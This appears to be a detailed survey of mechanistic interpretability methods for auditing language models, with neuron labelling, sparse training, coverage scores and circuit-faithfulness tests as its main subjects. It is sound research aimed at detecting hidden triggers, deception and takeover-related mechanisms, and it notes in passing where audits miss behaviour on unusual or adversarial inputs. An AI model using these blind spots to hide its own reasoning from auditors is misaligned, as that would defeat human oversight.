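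But the two figures measure different things. For *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron and then predict the neuron's activations from that description. The 1.7% are the neurons whose descriptions scored above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The new figure is based on Cammarata's judgement, made with the help of modern AI tools, of whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can easily have one main meaning and still have a description that scores poorly. For example, if it responds to V shapes in general but the description mentions only cats, the predictions will be poor.

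Better tools probably account for part of the rise. For example, one tool in the audit of Qwen failed to detect that the Titanic neuron often activates when "boat" comes next, because it used only the preceding text. Researchers would have to repeat the 2023 prediction test on the same neurons with current models to find out how much of the rise is real. The often-quoted jump from 1.7% to 90% is even less informative, because the two figures also come from different models.

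### Follow-up studies and objections

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It tests descriptions in several ways, including whether they allow a model to predict the neuron's activations, so it is closer to the 2023 work than the essay is. It concludes that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. On sparsity, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites Tigges and colleagues' finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%.

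That supports labelling neurons by their strong activations. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because the loss is an average over ordinary text. A behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts could depend on the weak activations and barely affect that average.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons write to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still respond to very different inputs while having the same effect on the output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

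The automatic description of that neuron didn't mention John, so an auditor who relied on such descriptions could overlook a neuron that mattered. The description came from Choi and colleagues' project, which also supplied the labels for the Dallas circuit in Llama.

Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a fact may be readable from a group of neurons without being stored in any single one, and a search for a single "bioweapons neuron" could fail even if the model has the relevant knowledge.

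Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less impressed by the essay, calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still seem to have more than one meaning.

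Nanda is also concerned that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but cannot guarantee a complete picture, Hindustan Times reports. This objection matters more for audits than his other one, and would apply even if every label were right. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The hypothetical model has about 21 trillion pairs of neurons, so an auditor could not check even the pairs one at a time. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

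His partial answer, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, is that each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, so the work gets easier as more neurons are explained. He also expects "deception" to consist of many smaller parts that researchers will recognise only by studying the network as a whole. He says it is highly speculative that this could be most of what interpretability needs.

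Other researchers were also sceptical. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone can know the topic of nearly every neuron without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

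Readable neurons would also leave other parts of the model unexplained. In the hypothetical model, 6.6 million neurons write to a residual stream with only 16,384 dimensions, so their directions must overlap there even if each neuron has a clear role. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable but expects researchers to need separate methods for the residual stream and for attention.

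Cammarata reports similar results using neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques work on those labs' closed models, whose architectures are not public, though at least some of the work seems likely to transfer.

### Training models with sparse weights

A developer could also simplify circuits by removing most of a model's connections. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

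The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

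Another circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far to track how deeply lists are nested. The researchers correctly predicted that a long text would dilute this average and mislead the model.

However, Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of similar ability. Training the hypothetical model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $44 million at the H100 price used earlier. A sparse model that matched it would cost between $4.4 billion and $44 billion to train and would be far more expensive to run. Larger sparse models balanced ability and readability better, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

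To study an ordinary model without replacing it, researchers have trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They can change a readable part of the sparse model, translate the change and see how it affects the ordinary one. The early results were encouraging, but the sparse model is another trained stand-in, so this approach brings back the cost of training one and the doubt about whether it works in the same way as the original.

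Developers already use a milder form of sparsity to save computation, in mixture-of-experts models that activate only a few of their MLP blocks on each token. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in these experts are consistently less mixed in function than neurons in ordinary MLP layers, and that the difference grows as the model uses a smaller share of its experts. Cammarata found the two kinds of model roughly similar, perhaps because his measure already rated most neurons in both as having one main function. If Herbst and colleagues are right, commercial pressure may be making neurons easier to interpret at no extra cost to auditors.

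### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition takes a finished model and divides its weights into simple pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{test}}(x)=\sum_c m_c(x)\,u_c v_c^{\top}$$

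On a given input, a small extra network estimates how much each piece matters, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number $m_c$ between its estimate and 1, and checks whether the output stays the same. Training rewards low estimates, so a piece keeps a high one only if the model's output depends on it for that input.

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into pieces that are trained to add up to the actual weights, whereas SAEs and transcoders approximate what a layer does. It also applies to attention matrices, and Balsam expects it to be the right tool for attention.

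Splitting a model's weights into pieces still requires a large training run. Doing this exactly for every matrix of the hypothetical model would take at least 480 billion numbers, 1.5 times as many as the model has weights. That is about a fiftieth of the size of the smallest cross-layer transcoder, but training involves running the original model repeatedly with different pieces reduced.

The early experiments used models far smaller than this. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs (2025) extended it to GPT-2 small and found pieces related to concepts such as golf and basketball.

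## Coverage: how much of a model's behaviour circuits explain

A circuit analysis explains only part of what a model does, whichever units the auditor uses. Published estimates of that part range from about 25% to 95%, mainly because they are percentages of different things.

| Measure | Share of what? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying insight | Prompts the researchers tried | About 25% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
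| Next-token match | Correct predictions made with under 80% confidence | 50% (18-layer research model) |
| Replacement score | Influence on the output | 61% (18-layer model, one prompt); 62% (Qwen3-8B, mean of 100 prompts) |
| Completeness score | Inputs to the graph's nodes, weighted by influence | 80% and 90% (same prompts) |
| Variance reconstructed | Variation in MLP outputs | About 78% (Haiku); 73% (Qwen3-8B) |
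| Behaviours with a known circuit | All distinct behaviours | Unknown |

### Prompts and next tokens

The lowest figure is the most relevant to an auditor. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. They base this on their own judgement and say it is difficult to quantify precisely, and other prompts could give a different share. They chose their published examples from the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

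A failure to find a mechanism can be hard to interpret. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the rhyming poems it examined from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may have lacked the relevant features.

The 50% figure is more objective. It measures how often the 18-layer replacement model, with 10 million features and no error nodes to correct it, predicted the same next token as the original model.

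To leave out trivial predictions, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The share of matches would probably be higher across all text, since a small error is less likely to overturn a confident prediction. But the filter also removes the model's wrong predictions, which are often the ones an auditor has to explain. A match shows only that the features carry enough information to produce the prediction, not that anyone understands it.

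### Replacement and completeness scores

The next two measures describe a single attribution graph. They use the same influence values that researchers use for pruning, in which the inputs to each node sum to 1. Every path back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node, so the influence of all the tokens and error nodes adds up to 1. The replacement score is the tokens' part of that total:

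$$\text{replacement}=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{t,e}$$

Here $B_{t,e}$ is the influence of token $e$ on the output $t$. The score counts only paths to the output that start at a prompt token rather than an error node.

The completeness score gives partial credit. For each feature, and for the output, it takes the share of the node's direct input that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. It then averages these shares:

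$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v}$$

In this formula, $f_v$ is the explained share of node $v$'s input, and $w_v$ is the node's influence on the output. The output has a weight of 1.

The same prompt can have a high completeness score and a low replacement score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a question through a chain of five features. The output gets 90% of its input from the fifth feature and 10% from an error node. Each feature likewise gets 90% from the one before it, and the first gets 90% from a prompt token. Every node is 90% explained, so the completeness score is 0.90. But the path from the prompt to the output has six steps, so the replacement score is $0.9^6$, or 0.53. An auditor could report either 90% or 53% coverage from this graph.

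The two definitions imply an exact relationship. An error node can affect the output only through the nodes it feeds, so the total influence of all error nodes is the sum of $w_v(1-f_v)$. The sum of the weights $w_v$ equals the average number of steps, $n$, from the output back to a token or an error node. It follows that

$$1-\text{replacement}=n\,(1-\text{completeness})$$

In the example, $n$ is 4.7 because some paths end early at error nodes, and 4.7 × 0.10 gives the missing 0.47. For a given completeness score, the replacement score therefore falls as the model's reasoning gets longer. An auditor who wants to trace a decision to its cause in the prompt should look at the replacement score.

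Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 on one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the 0.61 replacement score as though it described the whole model.

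The CLT thus explained each node's input only slightly better than the per-layer transcoders did. Most of the gain in the replacement score came from shorter paths, which by the formula above averaged about two steps in the CLT graph and three in the per-layer transcoder graph. If the original model takes the extra steps, the CLT graph scores higher partly because it leaves them out.

The 2026 paper *Cross-Layer TopK* trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with about 1.2 million features on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters. Over 100 prompts, its graphs averaged 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. Draye and colleagues, also in 2026, report averages of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

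The prompts and dictionaries differed as well as the model sizes, so the smaller models' higher scores don't show that coverage falls with size. The Qwen test used only correct predictions, made with at most about 82% confidence, of rare words that had not appeared in the prompt. Draye and colleagues' GPT-2 graph, which has a replacement score of 0.77, is for an easy prompt, "The opposite of 'large' is".

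### What a high graph score leaves out

Neither score measures how well a person understands the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) points out that a graph using every neuron in the model would have no error nodes and a replacement score of 1.0. Nobody could read a graph that large. The scores also take the frozen attention patterns as given, so a graph can score well without showing why the model attended to one answer over another.

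The published scores usually describe the full graph, which people don't read. When Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as unexplained, completeness drops. For one prompt about an acronym, the results were:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in their papers are even simpler, and the researchers chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain. Many of the missing features are necessary but uninteresting. In an addition problem, for example, some features represent only that the prompt is about maths. An auditor can reasonably leave out such features, but someone must first check that they are harmless.

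A stricter version of the scores counts only features that someone has put into a labelled group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses this version, which comes from the website Neuronpedia. In this version, the replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that flows through grouped features. The score is closer to what a person has interpreted, although careless grouping can raise it as much as careful grouping. An audit report that quotes a replacement score would need to state which version it used.

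### Reconstructed variance

A dictionary's reconstruction error measures coverage of the model's activations instead of its behaviour. The usual form is the fraction of variance unexplained, which for one layer is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar{y}\|^2}$$

where $y$ is the layer's true MLP output, $\hat{y}$ is the dictionary's estimate and $\bar{y}$ is the average output. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1.

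The largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained had a normalised error of 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Haiku. The Qwen CLT left 27% of the variance unexplained. Shi and colleagues report that an earlier set of SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance at one middle layer.

The unexplained share varies widely between layers, which an average does not show. When *Cross-Layer TopK* gave every layer of Qwen the same number of active features, the unexplained share was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36, and less than 4% in the last. Allowing the CLT to use more of its features in the difficult layers reduced the error there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues found that features in the middle layers of their models tend to be more abstract. If the same is true of Qwen, the CLT does worst in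 the layers where an auditor would look for concepts such as deception.

Variance is also a poor guide to what affects the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski built replacement models from each layer's most active neurons and a trained linear correction. These models left much more variance unexplained than transcoders did, but matched the original model's output probabilities more closely. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to behaviour. However, they trained the correction partly to match the outputs, which may account for some of the replacement models' advantage.

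Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case from Gurnee and colleagues, who split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. The smaller part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the larger part did this in only 5% of trials. Shi and colleagues found no replication of this result. If it holds more widely, a dictionary could reconstruct over 90% of the variance and still miss most of what drives the output.

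Graph scores and unexplained variance can also rank designs differently. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a more conventional CLT for Qwen left 32% of the variance unexplained, the most of the four designs, but had the second-best replacement score. It used 452 active features per token instead of 360, so its graphs had more routes that avoided error nodes.

### Dark matter

Researchers call the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct its "dark matter". If this were random noise, an auditor could largely ignore it. Engels and colleagues tested this on SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models by training a linear regression to predict each SAE's error from its input activation.

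Shi and colleagues report that the regression explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error's coordinates on average, depending on the SAE, and it explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. The errors are therefore systematic. They also persist, because larger dictionaries tend to badly reconstruct the same tokens that small ones do.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the error is a mixture of features the SAE has not learned, a dense component that no short list of features can describe, and errors that the SAE itself introduces. A larger dictionary should help with the first of these but may do little about the other two. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted this curve to the fraction of variance unexplained:

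$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}$$

where $N$ is the number of features. The curve gives 25% for 131,000 features, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. It never falls below 18.6%, however large the dictionary. This floor is an extrapolation, and a different kind of dictionary might have a lower one.

Other results also suggest that part of the activations may lack the structure that dictionaries are meant to capture. Gao and colleagues found a similar floor when they scaled up SAEs, and they compared real activations with random data of the same dimension. Their fitted exponents imply that doubling the dictionary reduces the error above the floor by about 16% on GPT-2 small's activations, but reduces the error on random data by only about 3%. If part of a model's activity resembles the random data, adding features is a very inefficient way to capture it.

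For the Qwen CLT, doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11% (for example, from 27% to 24%). The tests covered only a fourfold range of sizes, too narrow to show whether the unexplained variance would eventually stop falling. If the trend continued, halving it would take about 76 times as many features. Since training more features also takes more tokens, the training compute could rise by a factor of about 5,800. Doubling the number of active features reduces the unexplained variance by about 9%, but gives the auditor twice as many features to interpret.

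The dark matter also affects behaviour. Shi and colleagues report that the model performed much worse when Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error nodes from their SAE circuits. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness while relying on error nodes that nobody can interpret, unless the researcher removes those nodes before the test.

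### Gaps on unusual inputs

Dark matter seems to affect some inputs more than others. When Haiku refused a scrambled malware request, its graph had almost nothing but error nodes on the scrambled words. If dark matter is this uneven, an auditor who studies more prompts still can't expect the explained ones to be representative.

A dictionary is trained on ordinary text, so learning a feature that rarely appears there does little to reduce its training error. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, the dictionaries explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, two types of dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A third type recovered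 99.9% of them, so the failure is avoidable, but explained variance alone would not have shown it.

Attackers write unusual prompts to get past a model's safeguards, and the published averages are weak evidence of coverage on such prompts. Ameisen and colleagues and *Cross-Layer TopK* both computed their averages on ordinary text, and *Cross-Layer TopK* also discarded tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of them the first in a sequence. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack with a replacement score of 0.05, including it would lower Qwen's average of 0.617 by less than 0.0001.

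An auditor can at least see this kind of gap. If a graph consists mostly of error nodes, its replacement score is low, and the auditor knows not to trust any explanation based on the graph. Computing the score for a large set of attack prompts would show which ones the dictionary handles badly, and additional training on similar text might help. The score does not reveal when an explanation is missing because of frozen attention or an inactive feature.

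Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important safety-relevant computation. They say that finding no problem should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. For example, if there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful mechanism, and an audit would find it a quarter of the time, the chance after a clean result is still 7.7%.

### Listing a model's behaviours

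None of these measures gives the share of a model's behaviours for which anyone has found a circuit. Calculating that share requires a list of all the model's behaviours, which exists only for very restricted models. For example, the rules of chess provide a list of facts about the board that a chess model might represent.

Shi and colleagues describe a test of SAEs on a board-game model by Karvonen and colleagues. The test scored how well the best single feature identified each fact about the board, where 1 is perfect. The best SAEs scored 0.48, while linear probes, which are trained separately for each fact, scored 0.98. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs failed to isolate much of it in single features. Combinations of features did better, scoring 0.85 at reconstructing the board.

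Even here, the list of concepts was imperfect. The probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 chess strategy concepts, and the SAEs did worst on the same ones. People use these concepts, but the model may represent some of them poorly or not at all. An auditor who listed dangerous behaviours for a language model would face the same difficulty. If the dictionary had no feature for one of them, the dictionary might have missed it or the model might not represent it.

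In the most ambitious attempt to list language models' behaviours, Marks and colleagues used software to discover them without a person choosing the tasks, then found thousands of circuits for those behaviours. With this approach, the number of circuits need not be limited by how many tasks researchers can think of, and an auditor searching for unknown problems would not have to choose a task first.

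A count of circuits, even one in the thousands, does not measure how much of the model's behaviour they explain, because the count depends on how finely behaviours are divided. For example, adding two-digit numbers could count as one behaviour or several, because Haiku calculates the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately. A person might also count predicting the word "during" as one behaviour, although Haiku uses different features for it in different contexts. Splitting common behaviours into many smaller ones would raise the number of circuits without explaining anything more.

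Automatic lists may also leave out the behaviours that matter most. Software that searches a sample of ordinary text for patterns cannot list a behaviour that the sample never triggers, such as writing insecure code only when the prompt mentions a certain year. The sample would have to include agent tasks, attack prompts and other unusual situations, and even then it could lack a hidden trigger.

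Reading thousands of circuits would also take one person years. A more practical approach would be to fix a list of behaviours before the audit, draw a random sample from it and count every failed analysis. This would estimate what percentage of the listed behaviours circuits can explain, but the estimate would not apply to behaviours outside the list.

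## Faithfulness: whether a circuit is the mechanism the model uses

A circuit explains a behaviour only if the model uses that circuit to produce it. Researchers test this by switching off parts of the model and measuring how the behaviour changes. These experiments can show that a part matters, but very different circuits can pass the same tests. Attribution graphs raise another doubt because they describe a stand-in for the model, and the stand-in may reach the same answer as the model by different steps.

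### Three tests and a formula

If a circuit is the whole mechanism behind a behaviour, it should reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the model. The behaviour should also fail without the circuit, and removing any part of the circuit should have an effect. To test this, researchers ablate parts of the model, which means replacing their activations with something uninformative, such as zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from another prompt.

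The usual score for the first test is

$$F=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part ablated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 1 with everything ablated. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 67%. Some researchers leave out the baseline, as Wang and colleagues did for their 87%. In this example, that would raise the score to 75%.

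The same formula works for the second test if $C$ stands for everything except the circuit. If ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1.6, the rest of the model scores 20%, which means it retains a fifth of the behaviour.

A faithfulness score can also exceed 100%. Two heads in GPT-2's name circuit lower the logit of the correct name, so a circuit that left them out could outperform the full model. A circuit that scores 120% is as far from the model's behaviour as one that scores 80%, because 100% means the circuit matches the full model's performance.

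The circuits that researchers interpret are often much less faithful than the circuits they publish scores for. For example, the feature circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of only 21%, according to the 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues.

### Scores that depend on the method

A faithfulness score depends on the circuit and also on how the researchers ablated everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then rescored GPT-2's name circuit under different procedures:

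| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every word position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Average the replacement activations over more prompts | Higher |
| Name the giver first ("When John and Mary") | Higher |
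| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections at specific positions, the procedure closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed, gave a median score well over 100%.

The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.5/2.05, or 73%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 50% and 1,000%, which average 525%. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and scores varied widely even within the middle half of the prompts. An auditor who has to explain one incident therefore can't rely on a good average.

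The choice of ablation can also change what counts as the right circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny model built from a known program to calculate what share of the characters so far are "x". The model needs to know each character's position. Replacing activations with zeros destroys that information, so the connection that carries it looks essential. The same connection looks irrelevant if the replacement activations come from another text, because they carry the same position information.

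This explains why ACDC had seemed to do badly on such models when it replaced activations with ones from other inputs. Conmy and colleagues had compared its circuits with an answer key that was correct only when activations were replaced with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used a key that matched the replacement method, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

No choice of ablation is neutral, because the ablation partly defines the task. If an auditor replaces activations outside the circuit with zeros, the circuit for the names task has to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all, whereas replacing them with averages over similar sentences leaves only the choice between the names to explain. Auditors should therefore choose the ablation before seeing any scores, since it would otherwise be easy to pick one that favours their preferred explanation.

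### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the three criteria into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. The researchers allowed a probability between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's performance on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
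- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To estimate the effect of a useless connection, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into tiny models and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
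|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence, small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation, small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Names task, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Many connections in the GPT-2 circuits were unnecessary, since removing about 20% of them from the names circuit, or about 50% from the years circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. Still, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

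The equivalence test ignores how large the difference is between a circuit and the full model, so a good circuit can fail it. One that scored 1% below the full model on every prompt would fail, though most auditors would gladly accept it. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes unless there is evidence of a problem in the data, and the researchers did not measure how often the tests would miss one.

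In both GPT-2 tasks, replacing the circuit's activations with those from matched prompts reduced performance more than replacing the entire model's activations did. This did not happen when the replacements were zeros. The size of the drop may therefore depend on the replacement data as much as on the circuit. This casts doubt on the common practice of treating a large drop after ablating a circuit as evidence that it is the right one.

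### Many circuits can pass

Even a perfect score doesn't show that a circuit is the only possible explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

A network with six hidden neurons contained 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. A circuit can be interpreted by assigning each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matches the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of the network.

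Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". They tried these two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A group counted as a match only if changing its neurons altered the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding step would alter the algorithm's. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so they could not tell from interventions alone which one the network used.

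The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Training the network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These are toy networks, and a language model that does thousands of things may allow fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem might not carry over, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears. There is some sign of the problem in language models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes evidence that the circuits EAP-IG finds change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour.

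Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account because it needs one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts behaviour and allows people to control it. Such an explanation may be enough for an auditor who wants to correct one failure, but not for one who wants to monitor an intermediate step, such as a decision to deceive, since that step may exist in one valid explanation and not in another.

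### Good scores from random networks

In circuits made of features, the labels may also be wrong, or the features may not be units that the model uses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the usual check to untrained models, measuring how well automatic descriptions of features predict when those features activate.

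Researchers took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then trained SAEs on the activations of both the original and the randomised models, and scored 100 features from each SAE. The scores were similar in many settings, though the gap was clearer in the smallest models than in the larger ones.

One likely reason is that text already has a sparse structure, and a random network can preserve it. Each time the word "dog" appears, a random network starts from the same vector, so an SAE can still learn a feature for "dog". When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the descriptions did no better than chance.

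A different measure, the range of tokens each feature responds to, did separate the models. Features from the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas those from later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score for descriptions can't show that SAEs learn something useful from trained models. They do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing useful.

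In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, they fixed those parts at random values, or kept them close to such values, and trained the rest. For descriptions, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and ordinary ones 0.90. For picking out a concept with a single feature, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72.

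They also did as well on an intervention test, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72. In this test, researchers edit features to change one fact about a subject and leave others alone, for example changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French. The researchers train a mask to select which of the SAE's 73,728 features to edit, and with so many available, some combination may work even if few are meaningful.

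The strongest baseline in this comparison could still learn a lot, so the result is less damning for SAEs than it first appears. Each feature's direction could move until its cosine similarity to its random starting direction fell to 0.8. A direction that has moved that far can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept, while a random direction in this model would typically have about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for ordinary SAEs. Training therefore does improve the features, but by less than a score of 0.72 alone would suggest. The study did not test transcoders, which attribution graphs use.

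### Does the stand-in work like the model?

A transcoder could reproduce a model's activations perfectly on ordinary text and still compute them differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues call the match between the transcoder's internal steps and the model's "mechanistic faithfulness", and they tested it in two ways.

In the first test, the researchers ablated every feature, one at a time, in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graphs had assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. Squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, so the graphs account for about half of the variation in the rankings.

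This is useful evidence that the graphs pick out real effects, but the test ignored whether each effect was positive or negative. If the graph showed one feature promoting another and the model did the opposite, the pair could still count as a match. The test also covered only effects between features in the dictionary, so it could not reveal mechanisms the dictionary missed. *DifFRACT* ran a similar test on an image generator and reports comparable results.

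For the second test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of that error comes from the difference in direction, since a cosine of 0.8 would leave an error of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, even if the sizes matched as well as possible.

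The differences then compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the effects gradually became less accurate, and their size could become extremely inaccurate, possibly because the replacement model freezes the normalisation steps. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, since the researchers froze attention in both models. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size. Training a larger dictionary could therefore improve coverage while making the replacement model less like the original.

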